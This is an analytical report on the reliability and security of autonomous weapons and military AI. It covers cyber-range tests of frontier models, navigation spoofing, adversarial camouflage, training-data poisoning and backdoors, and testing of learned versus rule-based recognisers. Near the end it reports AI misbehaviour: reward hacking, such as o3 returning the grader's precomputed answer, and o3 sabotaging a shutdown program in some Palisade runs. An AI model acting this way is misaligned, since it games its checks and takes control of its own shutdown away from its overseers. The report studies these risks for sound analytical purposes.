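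AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

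The conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main limits: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and the software lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

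None of the targets was a weapon. A missile's flight computer has little in common with an office network and may have no network connection. The results are more relevant to the ordinary computers that support a weapon, such as those of the supplier that writes its software updates or the base that stores its mission plans. Attempts have also become cheap. A typical successful run by the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so an attacker could afford to try many networks.

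The safeguards a developer puts on its model offer less protection once anyone can download a similar model and run it privately. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best downloadable model was four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. However, a new version of a weapon's software may need months of testing, whereas a company can update an office computer overnight.

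### Jamming and spoofing in Ukraine

Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals are faint when they reach the receiver. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and a signal weakens with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 kilometres from a drone is a thousand times closer, so at the same transmitting power its signal arrives about a million times stronger.

The war in Ukraine shows how jamming can make precision weapons less accurate. The American Excalibur artillery shell steers itself to coordinates by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Ukrainian assessments leaked to the press described a similar drop over a longer period.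 These figures are second-hand, and crews may have used the shell in harder conditions as the war went on, but accuracy clearly fell, and no peacetime accuracy test would have predicted this.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause.

Ukraine has used spoofing against Russia's long-range Shahed drones, which fly to fixed coordinates. False navigation signals make a drone miscalculate its position and drift off course. The Ukrainian air force counts these drones as "lost", separately from those it shoots down, and some have strayed into Belarus or back into Russia. The "lost" count also includes decoys that may have run out of fuel, so it is an uncertain measure of spoofing. Russia has responded with antennas that filter out signals from the wrong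 direction, so the success rate of any one technique keeps changing.

Excalibur and the Shahed go to coordinates that people chose, so a navigation error makes them miss. The same error could be worse in a weapon that searches an area and picks its own targets. If its commander has confined it to an empty stretch of front and spoofing shifts its estimated position by ten kilometres, it may look for targets in a town while its software still places it inside the permitted area. Onboard cameras that compare the ground with stored maps can detect such errors, but they are less useful at night, in cloud or over featureless fields.

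### Patterns that fool recognition models

An adversarial input is an image or object that someone has altered to make a recognition model make a mistake. The attacker usually starts with a digital pattern, measures how it changes the model's output, and adjusts it until the model fails. Such patterns often work very well on a computer but are harder to get working outdoors, because printing changes their colours and the camera's height and angle vary.

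In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested printed patterns on real cars. They placed poster-sized sheets on the roofs or long strips around the cars, then filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's confidence score for vehicles fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. The strips had worked best in simulation, but the roof sheets were more effective outdoors.

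That is a substantial effect, but the attackers had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which is an old model. Lower confidence also does not always mean that the detector misses the car. In the simulated tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 20%, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6%, so much of the drop came from covering part of the car.

In a smaller physical test, reported in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) put a printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above. The decal never hid a vehicle in 21 comparisons at the intended range of simulated heights. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, and their simulation had predicted about 12%, so the test does not show whether the attack fails in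 the physical world or just works rarely. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

In their simulations, the decal quickly became less effective with distance. Against a model that labels each pixel of an image, it succeeded in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres, where the camera no longer resolved its detail. A drone in its final dive would pass through the distances at which the decal works best, but often at an angle that makes the decal less effective.

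Camouflage that covers the whole vehicle works better than a decal. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car, about ten percentage points lower than in simulation. It counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 50%. The camouflage worked at least as well on detectors that were not used to design it as on those that were, so attackers may not need a copy of the enemy's model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success, but on an 18-centimetre printed car with the camouflage projected onto it in near-darkness.

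Radio sensors can be deceived as well as cameras. Some air defences find drones by detecting their radio signals, and *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes interfering signals that still misled such detectors when the researchers transmitted them over the air. The drone in that test stayed on a known channel, which made the attack easier.

Most of this research is about hiding a target. A hidden tank is a military problem, but it does not by itself lead a weapon to attack the wrong thing. An enemy must make a civilian or friendly object look like a target to cause that, and the tests above did not measure this.

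### Disguise without any computing

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, compared attempts to hide an uncrewed attack boat from a port's defensive camera system with attempts to make the system label the boat as harmless. In digital tests, patterns on the hull hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 combinations tested made the system label a hostile boat as harmless. If the port also had radar, hiding the boat from the camera would not be enough, because a radar track with no matching boat on camera would raise an alarm.

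An old-fashioned disguise gets past both the camera and the radar. Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked ships with converted fishing boats, some with dummies on board. The camera shows a fishing boat and the radar detects a boat in the same place, so comparing them reveals no conflict. The attacker needs no knowledge of the software, and the disguise can also fool a human lookout.

Reifschneider therefore tested ways to check whether a boat's movement fits its appearance, using recorded tracks of real vessels with simulated attacks added at the end. A check on how fast a supposed leisure boat was closing on the port caught 94–95% of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, while a check on speed alone caught 12%. An attacker could stay below both limits, but would then need about 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles. An attacker who turned towards the port late could cut the warning to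 about a minute.

The two checks together also flagged 12.3% of innocent leisure boats. That rate may be acceptable if a patrol boat investigates each alarm, but not if an alarm allows a gun to fire. A disguise can therefore endanger civilians even when it fails, because the defender must be more suspicious of every real fishing boat.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a recognition model before anyone installs it in a weapon. In the 2017 BadNets experiment, researchers at New York University added altered pictures to the training data of a road-sign classifier. The finished model recognised ordinary signs about as well as before, but it usually classified a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. It would have passed standard tests because they contained no stickers.

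An attacker may need to alter only a little training data. In 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and language models learn from text, so the number does not transfer to target recognition. But the finding undermines the idea that a very large dataset dilutes a few bad examples until they are harmless.

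Armies have particular reasons to worry about data poisoning. They train recognition models partly on footage of enemy equipment, and the enemy has some control over what that footage shows. Developers may also start from a free public model whose training data nobody in the military has inspected. However, the evidence on poisoning so far comes from laboratories, and after a strike it would be hard to distinguish poisoning from an ordinary recognition error.

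### Behavioural hacking and the cost of being predictable

In behavioural hacking, an attacker learns how a weapon responds and then creates a situation that triggers a useful response, without needing to break into the system. Since 2024 Russia has sent cheap decoy drones along with its armed Shaheds, partly so that Ukraine's air defences spend ammunition on them. People usually decide whether to fire in Ukraine, so the tactic works on human crews too. An automatic defence with a fixed rule would be easier to exploit because it would respond the same way every time.

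A more dangerous form of deception would exploit a weapon's permission to fire in self-defense. If a drone always fires back at the source of a certain radar signal, an enemy could place an emitter of that signal beside a hospital. The drone's software would identify the emitter correctly but launch an attack that its operators never wanted.

This creates a conflict within Scharre's account of control. Operators need to predict what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can make the same prediction can exploit it. Random variation in the weapon's behaviour would hinder the enemy but also confuse the operators. Secrecy is a better answer, because operators can know the weapon's rules while the enemy does not. However, it becomes less effective once the enemy has watched the weapon in use or recovered its software from a wreck, as investigators did at Zaporizhzhia.

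People are harder to exploit than software in some ways. Scharre points out that a soldier who received a radio order to attack friendly forces would probably take it for an enemy ruse, while software has only the checks that someone wrote into it. But people's advantage is a little smaller than this example suggests. Deception has worked on human commanders throughout the history of war, and an operator whose only information comes from a spoofed sensor has little reason to doubt it.

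### Would cutting the link keep hackers out?

If a weapon accepts no outside commands after launch, an adversary cannot control it by sending forged ones. Some supporters of full autonomy therefore argue that cutting the communications link makes a weapon safer from hacking. Cutting the link also makes jamming it pointless and removes radio transmissions that could reveal the weapon's position.

Cutting a weapon's communications link closes only one route of attack. Engineers still have to load software, maps and target data before launch, and those files can carry malware. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control computers had no internet connection. It probably got in on USB drives or contractors' equipment. Adversaries can also still fool a disconnected weapon's sensors with spoofing, decoys and adversarial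 patterns. Without the link, operators cannot recall the weapon if malware compromises it.

The choice therefore depends on whether the link prevents more harm than it invites. Leaving aside its military value, the link is worth keeping if:

f × (U − C) > h × H

A link that lets a person intervene reduces wrongful attacks overall if f(U − C) > hH. Here f is the chance of an ordinary failure per mission, U is the number of wrongful attacks that follow if nobody can intervene, and C is the number if somebody can. The chance per mission that an enemy takes control through the link is h, and H is the number of wrongful attacks that follow. Suppose one mission in 1,000 goes wrong, a person can reduce the wrongful attacks from ten to one, and a hijacked weapon makes ten. The link is then worth keeping unless enemies hijack more than 9 missions in 10,000, which is nearly as often as ordinary failures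 occur.

If jamming blocks four out of five attempts to intervene, the link prevents only a fifth as much harm, and the hijacking rate above which it does more harm than good falls to fewer than 2 in 10,000 missions. Nobody knows the real values, and averages don't account for the possibility that one exploit works on a whole fleet at once. Still, the threat of hacking justifies removing human control only if there is evidence that hijacking is likely enough to cause more harm than human corrections prevent.

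Designers can also take a middle course and limit the link to an encrypted order to stop, so that an enemy who broke the encryption could disable the weapon but not choose its targets. Rules for what the weapon does if it loses the link, such as attacking only targets approved in advance, limit the damage further.

### When automated systems react to each other

Two systems can each behave as designed and still produce a result that neither side wanted. The day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, another Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, but each side had treated the other's defensive reaction as a threat even though they were allies, and opposing forces have more reason to do so.

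Scharre's main example of such interactions at machine speed is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. The first official report traced it to a program selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures for an investment fund. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. The sale would normally have taken hours, but the program completed it in 20 minutes.

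Others dispute this explanation. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working in London, with manipulating the market by placing large orders he meant to cancel, so that other traders' programs would react. Scharre treats this as a possible case of behavioural hacking. An American regulator called Sarao "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. But many economists doubt that one trader could have caused a fall of that size, and several studies point to a combination of causes. A later study by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse.

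The crash stopped after an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Most prices recovered within the hour, and the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. Regulators have since added more circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. These breakers halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

The analogy with automated trading understates the danger in some ways, because war has no exchange that can pause both sides and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. It also exaggerates the danger in other ways. Trading programs all respond to the same prices and can make thousands of trades a second at almost no cost, whereas weapons have to travel, run out of ammunition and often cannot detect one another. A fast chain reaction seems more plausible between missile defences, or in cyberspace,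 than between slow ground vehicles. States can also build pauses into their own weapons, such as a limit on the number of shots before a person must approve more, but each will worry that its enemy has not done the same.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983, which Stanislav Petrov correctly reported as a malfunction, shows how rivalry makes a technical error harder to correct. Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington and could have asked whether the missiles were real. But the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one, so their answer would have been useless. The Soviets also had only minutes to respond. At the time, some of them feared that a coming NATO exercise would be cover for a surprise attack.

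The Petrov case is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. No enemy system caused the alarm or reacted to it, and the satellites could only issue warnings. Nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have responded to a report of an attack, and they might well have waited for ground radars to confirm it. The case supports keeping a person between a warning and a nuclear response, which is a narrower claim than that automated forces tend to escalate.

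Wargames test that claim more directly. In one published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, experts played out a future crisis in East Asia with many autonomous weapons on both sides. The machines' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. In a 2024 simulation by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, language models made the decisions for eight fictional countries. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

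The RAND game shows a plausible sequence in which one side's machines respond to an incident before its leaders have decided how to treat it, and the other side mistakes the response for a deliberate choice. Neither the game nor the language-model study gives a probability of war. RAND's designers had to decide how the imaginary weapons would behave, and players risk nothing when they escalate. The language models in the second study are several generations old, and they were making national policy, a very different task from recognising a radar.

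## Learned behaviour compared with written rules

Engineers can write the rules a weapon uses to recognise a target, or they can train a model on examples. Older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot use written "if this, then that" rules, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which argues for legislation on military AI. Systems that identify vehicles and people in images now mostly rely on learned models. Learning from data mainly affects how well people can predict when a weapon will fail.

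### One radar vehicle, two recognisers

Suppose a drone has to find a truck that carries an enemy air-defence radar. An engineer who writes rules starts from what intelligence officers know about the truck. Its radar sends pulses at certain intervals in a certain frequency band. The truck is 9 to 11 metres long and has a mast behind the cab. The software checks each property in the radar signal or in an image, and reports a match only if all of them fall within the limits the engineer set.

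Anyone who can read the code can check these limits one by one. A reviewer might notice that a civilian weather radar would also match, or that the enemy could escape by changing frequency. If the drone attacks a weather radar, investigators can find the rule responsible, narrow it and repeat the tests. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss similarly found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad.

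To build a neural network, developers instead collect thousands of images and label each one "radar truck", "tank", "bus" and so on. The network converts the pixels of an image into a score for each label through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program compares the scores with the correct labels and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers stop and test the network on images they held back from training.

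People can inspect the images, the labels and the test results. They can also read every weight in the network, but usually no single weight stands for "mast" or "truck". A network can therefore score well for a bad reason without anyone noticing.

Shaya demonstrated this with MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that the US military released in the 1990s. The vehicles include the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft gun with its own radar. A modern network correctly identified 99.1% of the vehicles in the test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the remaining 16-pixel border. It still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle looked similar in the training and test images, so the network could learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle.

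The first network may not have relied on the field, because a network that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5%. Either clue was enough, so a tester can't tell from the score which one a network uses. An engineer would be unlikely to write a rule that identifies a radar truck by the grass beside it, and a reviewer would delete it. In a network, the same mistake may go unnoticed until the truck moves to another field.

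To correct a network, developers usually add images of the cases it got wrong and train it again. Retraining changes weights that also affect other images, so the developers have to repeat all the tests.

For rule-based systems, engineers commonly use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they work out how each part can fail and what would follow. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, point out that engineers cannot feasibly test a learned vision model on every possible input. A small greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take 256^16,384 forms, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Most of these images would look like static, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

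Alblas and colleagues tried to make an image recogniser's errors easier to understand. Their software groups test images by surroundings, and a second AI model describes each group in a few words. An engineer might learn, for example, that the recogniser fails in snow. The method found disturbances that the researchers had added to photographs of dogs. On military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not think the method can yet replace manual checks.

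### Learning from rewards

Labelled images can teach a network to name what is in a picture. Reinforcement learning trains software to act. The software tries actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training then makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is the expected value of:

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

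Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designers don't specify how to fly or when to fire, so training can produce tactics they would never have thought of, including bad ones.

Everything the designers care about has to be in the reward. Suppose a radar-hunting drone earns 10 points for destroying a radar truck, loses 5 for hitting anything else and gets nothing for holding fire. If the probability that an object is a radar truck is p, an attack earns on average:

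10p − 5(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above one third, so a drone that maximises its score will attack many objects that are probably not radar trucks. To make it hold fire below 95% certainty, the designers would have to raise the penalty from 5 points to 190. The software works correctly with either penalty, but with the lower one its objective is badly specified.

A reward can also measure the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained software to play a boat-racing game by rewarding the points it scored. The boat never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players did on average. Researchers call this reward hacking. Williams and Yampolskiy stress that such software has no awareness of breaking the rules, because it is doing exactly what its designers specified.

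### Fixed models and models that keep learning

Developers usually freeze a model's weights before release. A frozen recogniser gives essentially the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so testers can learn about all the copies by testing one. But every copy has the same flaws, and none adapts when the enemy repaints its vehicles.

ARI reports that the image-recognition component of the American Maven system at first had representative training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, American staff tried to use it to follow refugee movements there, but it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. The account comes from a podcast interview and gives no error rates.

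A model that kept learning during use could adapt without waiting for developers, but it would no longer be the model that testers approved. Copies would also diverge, since each would learn from different experience, and an enemy could try to influence what they learned. Blanchard and colleagues accept that such adaptation may improve performance but expect it to make a weapon less predictable.

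Armies can compromise by letting the weapon record data while engineers retrain the model at base and test the new version before anyone installs it. This keeps the tests meaningful but takes time. In Ukraine, where countermeasures can change within weeks, a model that needs six months of testing may be out of date when it arrives.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

People call weapons "unpredictable" for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

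Some unpredictability is random variation. Wind and sensor noise vary, so a drone may recognise a truck on one pass and miss it on another. Artillery fire also varies, and gunners use tables that give the expected spread of their shells. Repeated trials can measure this kind of variation well.

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it reaches its answers. A network that is no longer updated can be highly consistent even though nobody can explain its answers, and a long record in stable conditions may make it easier to predict than a readable program with millions of lines. Opacity does more harm after a failure, because investigators may not be able to tell what will trigger the next one. Software that explains a model's decisions may help, but Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a misleading explanation can be worse than a report of a malfunction with no explanation.

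Under distribution shift, a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on, and people do not know how it will behave because nobody has tested it there. It may respond to a camouflaged truck in snow the same way every time, but testers who have only tried the system in summer fields can't predict that response. Repeating the summer tests won't help, so they need to test the system in snow.

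A system trained on a badly specified objective can do what that objective rewards and still surprise people who expected it to do what they meant. The drone that attacks at one-third certainty would do so reliably, and trials scored with the same points as its training would count this as a success. The remedy is to judge the results by a different standard from the one used in training.

Unpredictability also has physical limits. Blanchard and colleagues note that a machine's hardware and software restrict what it can do. A drone with one warhead and fuel for 20 minutes cannot destroy a distant city, whatever its software does.

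### Where safe behaviour ends

Scharre points out that complex systems may behave predictably in most conditions while nobody knows where those conditions end. This applies especially to learned systems. In an experiment that illustrates such a limit, Shaya trained networks to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken at certain downward viewing angles, then tested them at other angles.

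Networks trained at a single angle were right 83–89% of the time at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, to 39% at 30 degrees and to 26% at 45 degrees.

An operator who knew these averages could avoid unfamiliar angles, but accuracy varied widely around them. At a 15-degree distance, it ranged from about 37% to 73%, depending on which angles Shaya had used. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help on average, so covering more conditions may require more data.

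Adding data for only some vehicles can make a recogniser worse at identifying the rest. In one test, most vehicle types had training images at the test angle but a few did not. With a 45-degree gap between their training images and the test angle, the network recognised those few types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. It misidentified most of their images as types it had seen from that angle. If an army adds new images of enemy radar trucks but not of similar civilian trucks, the update might therefore cause more false alarms.

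Random tests may also miss dangerous failures, so a system that copes with a noisy simulator may still fail badly in some rare situation. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately searched for disturbances that would make a trained agent fail, and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have revealed.

### Vision models under changing conditions

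Scharre's 2016 warning about neural networks relied on an experiment that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They generated random images, kept the ones a network scored highest for some label, altered those slightly and repeated the process. The resulting images looked like static or abstract patterns, but the network labelled some as animals or everyday objects with more than 99% confidence.

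The network was AlexNet, a now-outdated model that misclassified 42.6% of ordinary test images. The researchers also searched for images that would fool it, so the result does not indicate how often a camera would capture such an image by chance. It still shows that a high confidence score does not prove that a network was trained on anything similar.

Vision models have improved greatly since then. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 of them on pictures from 16 everyday categories with six kinds of artificial distortion. For example, they rebuilt pictures as mosaics of other pictures or covered them with image patches. They avoided common distortions such as blur because these are probably already in the training data of models trained on billions of web images. They also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for two and a half seconds.

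The best models matched or beat the best people overall, although people still did better on some of the strongest distortions. This is good evidence against the view that people always cope better with the unexpected. But even a strong model could fail suddenly. One recognised 99.8% of undistorted pictures and 88.2% of those with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, but only 24.6% of those covered with patches. After further training on the distortions, it recognised 67.4% of the patched pictures.

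*CNS-Bench* (2025), which gradually adds changes such as snow to images, also finds that accuracy falls at different rates for different changes. A model with good average accuracy across many conditions may therefore be nearly useless in one of them. Larger models held up better in the one family it compared by size.

Li and colleagues also found that models and people made mistakes on different pictures. They measured this with a score that is 0 if two observers' errors coincide no more often than chance predicts and 1 if they coincide completely. Scores comparing people with models ranged from 0 to 0.4.

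This is encouraging for human approval of attacks, which works best when the operator and the software make different mistakes. But if a person and a model are each wrong on 20% of pictures, even a score of 0.4 means that both are wrong on about 10% of them, compared with 4% if their errors were unrelated.

Results on military images are less encouraging. Alblas and colleagues used a general-purpose model, without special training for the task, to classify 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. They attribute the differences to video quality. The sample is small, and the model may have seen the videos during its original training, which would inflate the results.

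Training on more radar images has not solved the problem of new scenes either. Shaya's network scored 22.8% in new scenes on the dataset that *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images, which scored 16.8%. Other researchers have found SARATR-X slightly better than an ordinary network of the same type as Shaya's, so the ranking is uncertain, but both did badly.

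Developers can try to anticipate a change. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Heslinga (2026) expects detectors trained on vehicles without camouflage to do much worse when camouflage hides important features. Heslinga proposes also training them on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, with camouflage added by image-generating AI. This avoids the need for many real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, which are hard to collect. But it can only prepare a detector for camouflage that the developers thought of and the software drew realistically.

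### Are written rules safer?

Written rules can also surprise the people who write them. Eight American F-22 fighters suffered what Scharre calls a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

Large programs almost certainly contain undiscovered errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. Even at those lower rates, a program of 20 million lines, about the size of the F-35 fighter's software, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reduced errors in its space shuttle software to almost zero, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and whole teams of engineers checking it.

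ARI argues that failures of older systems were at least understandable afterwards. This is often true, but the conflicting accounts of the Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 show that readable code is not always enough to explain an accident.

Written rules also cannot handle every task. An engineer can describe a radar's signal with a few numbers because its designers gave it regular properties. Nobody can easily write down every way a parked truck can look from above, in rain, under a net or half behind a barn. If the rules set narrow limits, the software will miss most trucks, and if they set broad ones, it will match buses too. A learned recogniser can find combinations of features that nobody could write down.

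Written rules are safer when a few reliable measurements identify the target and little else in the area produces the same measurements. For a silent vehicle in a varied landscape, a learned recogniser may make fewer mistakes, but users will find those mistakes harder to predict. A fair comparison would test both in the same streets, including under conditions that neither team of developers had seen.

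### Learned control in fighter aircraft

The best-known tests of learned control in military aircraft come from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In 2020 software that the company Heron Systems had trained with reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The software had learned tactics that won in the simulation but were not always safe. It often fired from head-on at close range, which air force training rules restrict because the aircraft could collide. The simulator also gave it perfect information about its opponent's position.

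In December 2022 machine-learning software began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could take over at any time, the aircraft fired no weapons, and the test team began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to attacks. Officials said that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights and that the software broke no training rules.

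The Swedish manufacturer Saab ran similar tests in 2025, when software from the German company Helsing manoeuvred a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire. The pilot could take back control.

These tests are good evidence that learned software can fly an aircraft within strict limits for a short time. They are much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because the software didn't have to determine which aircraft was hostile or whether an object was a target. The safety pilots could also have corrected the software quickly, whereas nobody can correct a drone that has lost its radio link.

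### Can limits contain a learned component?

Designers can restrict what a learned component is allowed to do. Blanchard and colleagues list geographic limits, remote deactivation and limits on how long the weapon operates. A designer can also limit the number of attacks. If a recogniser mistakes buses for radar trucks, a limit of two attacks means that the drone can attack at most two buses, but it does not prevent the first attack.

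Geographic limits can also make errors less likely. An army that has trained and tested a recogniser on open farmland can confine the weapon to similar farmland. But weather, camouflage and civilian movements can all change within that area, and the limit fails if the enemy spoofs the weapon's navigation.

Designers can add a monitor that measures how much an image differs from the training data and blocks an attack if the difference is too large. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) cautions that a single threshold rarely separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. Suppose the drone examines 1,000 objects, 100 of them in unfamiliar conditions. A monitor that catches 90% of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly blocks 10% of the familiar ones would let 10 unfamiliar cases through and block 90 familiar ones. A stricter threshold would let fewer unfamiliar cases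 through but block more familiar ones.

Another approach is to put a rule-based layer around the learned component. F-16s have an automatic system of this kind for human pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground and takes control if a crash is imminent. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. A similar layer could stop learned software from flying an aircraft into the ground.

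This works because a computer can measure height, speed and position and compare them with a map. It has no equivalent way to measure whether a person is a civilian. If a rule against attacking civilians relies on the same recogniser that misclassified a civilian as a legitimate target, the rule will not prevent the attack.

A rule helps more when it uses other evidence. For example, a rule could allow the drone to attack a supposed radar truck only if a separate receiver detected the right radar signal coming from it. A bus that looked like the truck would then be safe, unless it was parked beside a real radar. The drone would also have to ignore every enemy radar that was switched off, so a designer who wants a learned recogniser in order to find silent vehicles cannot use this safeguard.

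### Reward hacking and resistance to shutdown

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) argue that testing and human control cannot make autonomous weapons reliable. In one of their scenarios, designers reward a system for reducing the sound of gunfire, and it starts attacking building sites and fireworks. In another, commanders recall a unit, but it keeps fighting because the order conflicts with its objective to "defend at all costs".

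These scenarios are hypothetical. Colijn and Podar did not test a weapon, and the technical work they cite is mostly general research on machine learning. Their argument depends on whether results from other systems apply to autonomous weapons.

There is good evidence of reward hacking in general-purpose models. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. Instead of speeding up the program, o3 found the correct answer that the grading software had already calculated and returned it. The same problem could arise in any weapon trained by reinforcement learning, because its designers also need a measure of success. The head-on attacks in DARPA's simulation are a mild military example, although they may have resulted as much from the simulator's rules as from the reward.

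Resistance to shutdown is a narrower concern. In 2025 Palisade Research, another group that tests AI models, told o3 to solve a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model could edit files, including the shutdown program. In 7 of 100 runs it sabotaged that program despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, and it did so far more often without the instruction. The experiment does not establish why the model sabotaged the program.

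An image recogniser that only outputs labels cannot resist shutdown, because it takes no actions and has no access to its own switch. A weapon could resist only if its software could influence whether a stop order took effect and its training had favoured continuing the mission. In the reward formula, stopping early means losing all later rewards, so training might favour ignoring the order if the software could do so without penalty. Designers can greatly reduce this risk by connecting the stop command to separate hardware that the learned software can't change.

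There is no public evidence that a weapon has resisted shutdown in this way. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator because the operator kept preventing it from earning points. After newspapers around the world reported the story, he said he had misspoken and that the scenario was a thought experiment. The air force said it had run no such simulation.

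The argument is therefore a reason to carefully test reward functions now, and to carefully test shutdown if militaries let general-purpose models control weapons. It doesn't show that existing weapons with simple recognisers would resist an order to stop.

### The 2026 dispute over frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the US defense department was trying to adopt them quickly. ARI reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth called for adoption at "wartime speed". It also reports that during the war against Iran, Claude was part of Maven, which is not an autonomous weapon.

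MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the Department of Defense wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, though he did not reject the weapons in principle. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that the dispute led to the collapse of a $200 million contract.

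OpenAI made an agreement with the department soon afterwards. It published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause's scope depends on those rules, and the department can change some of them.

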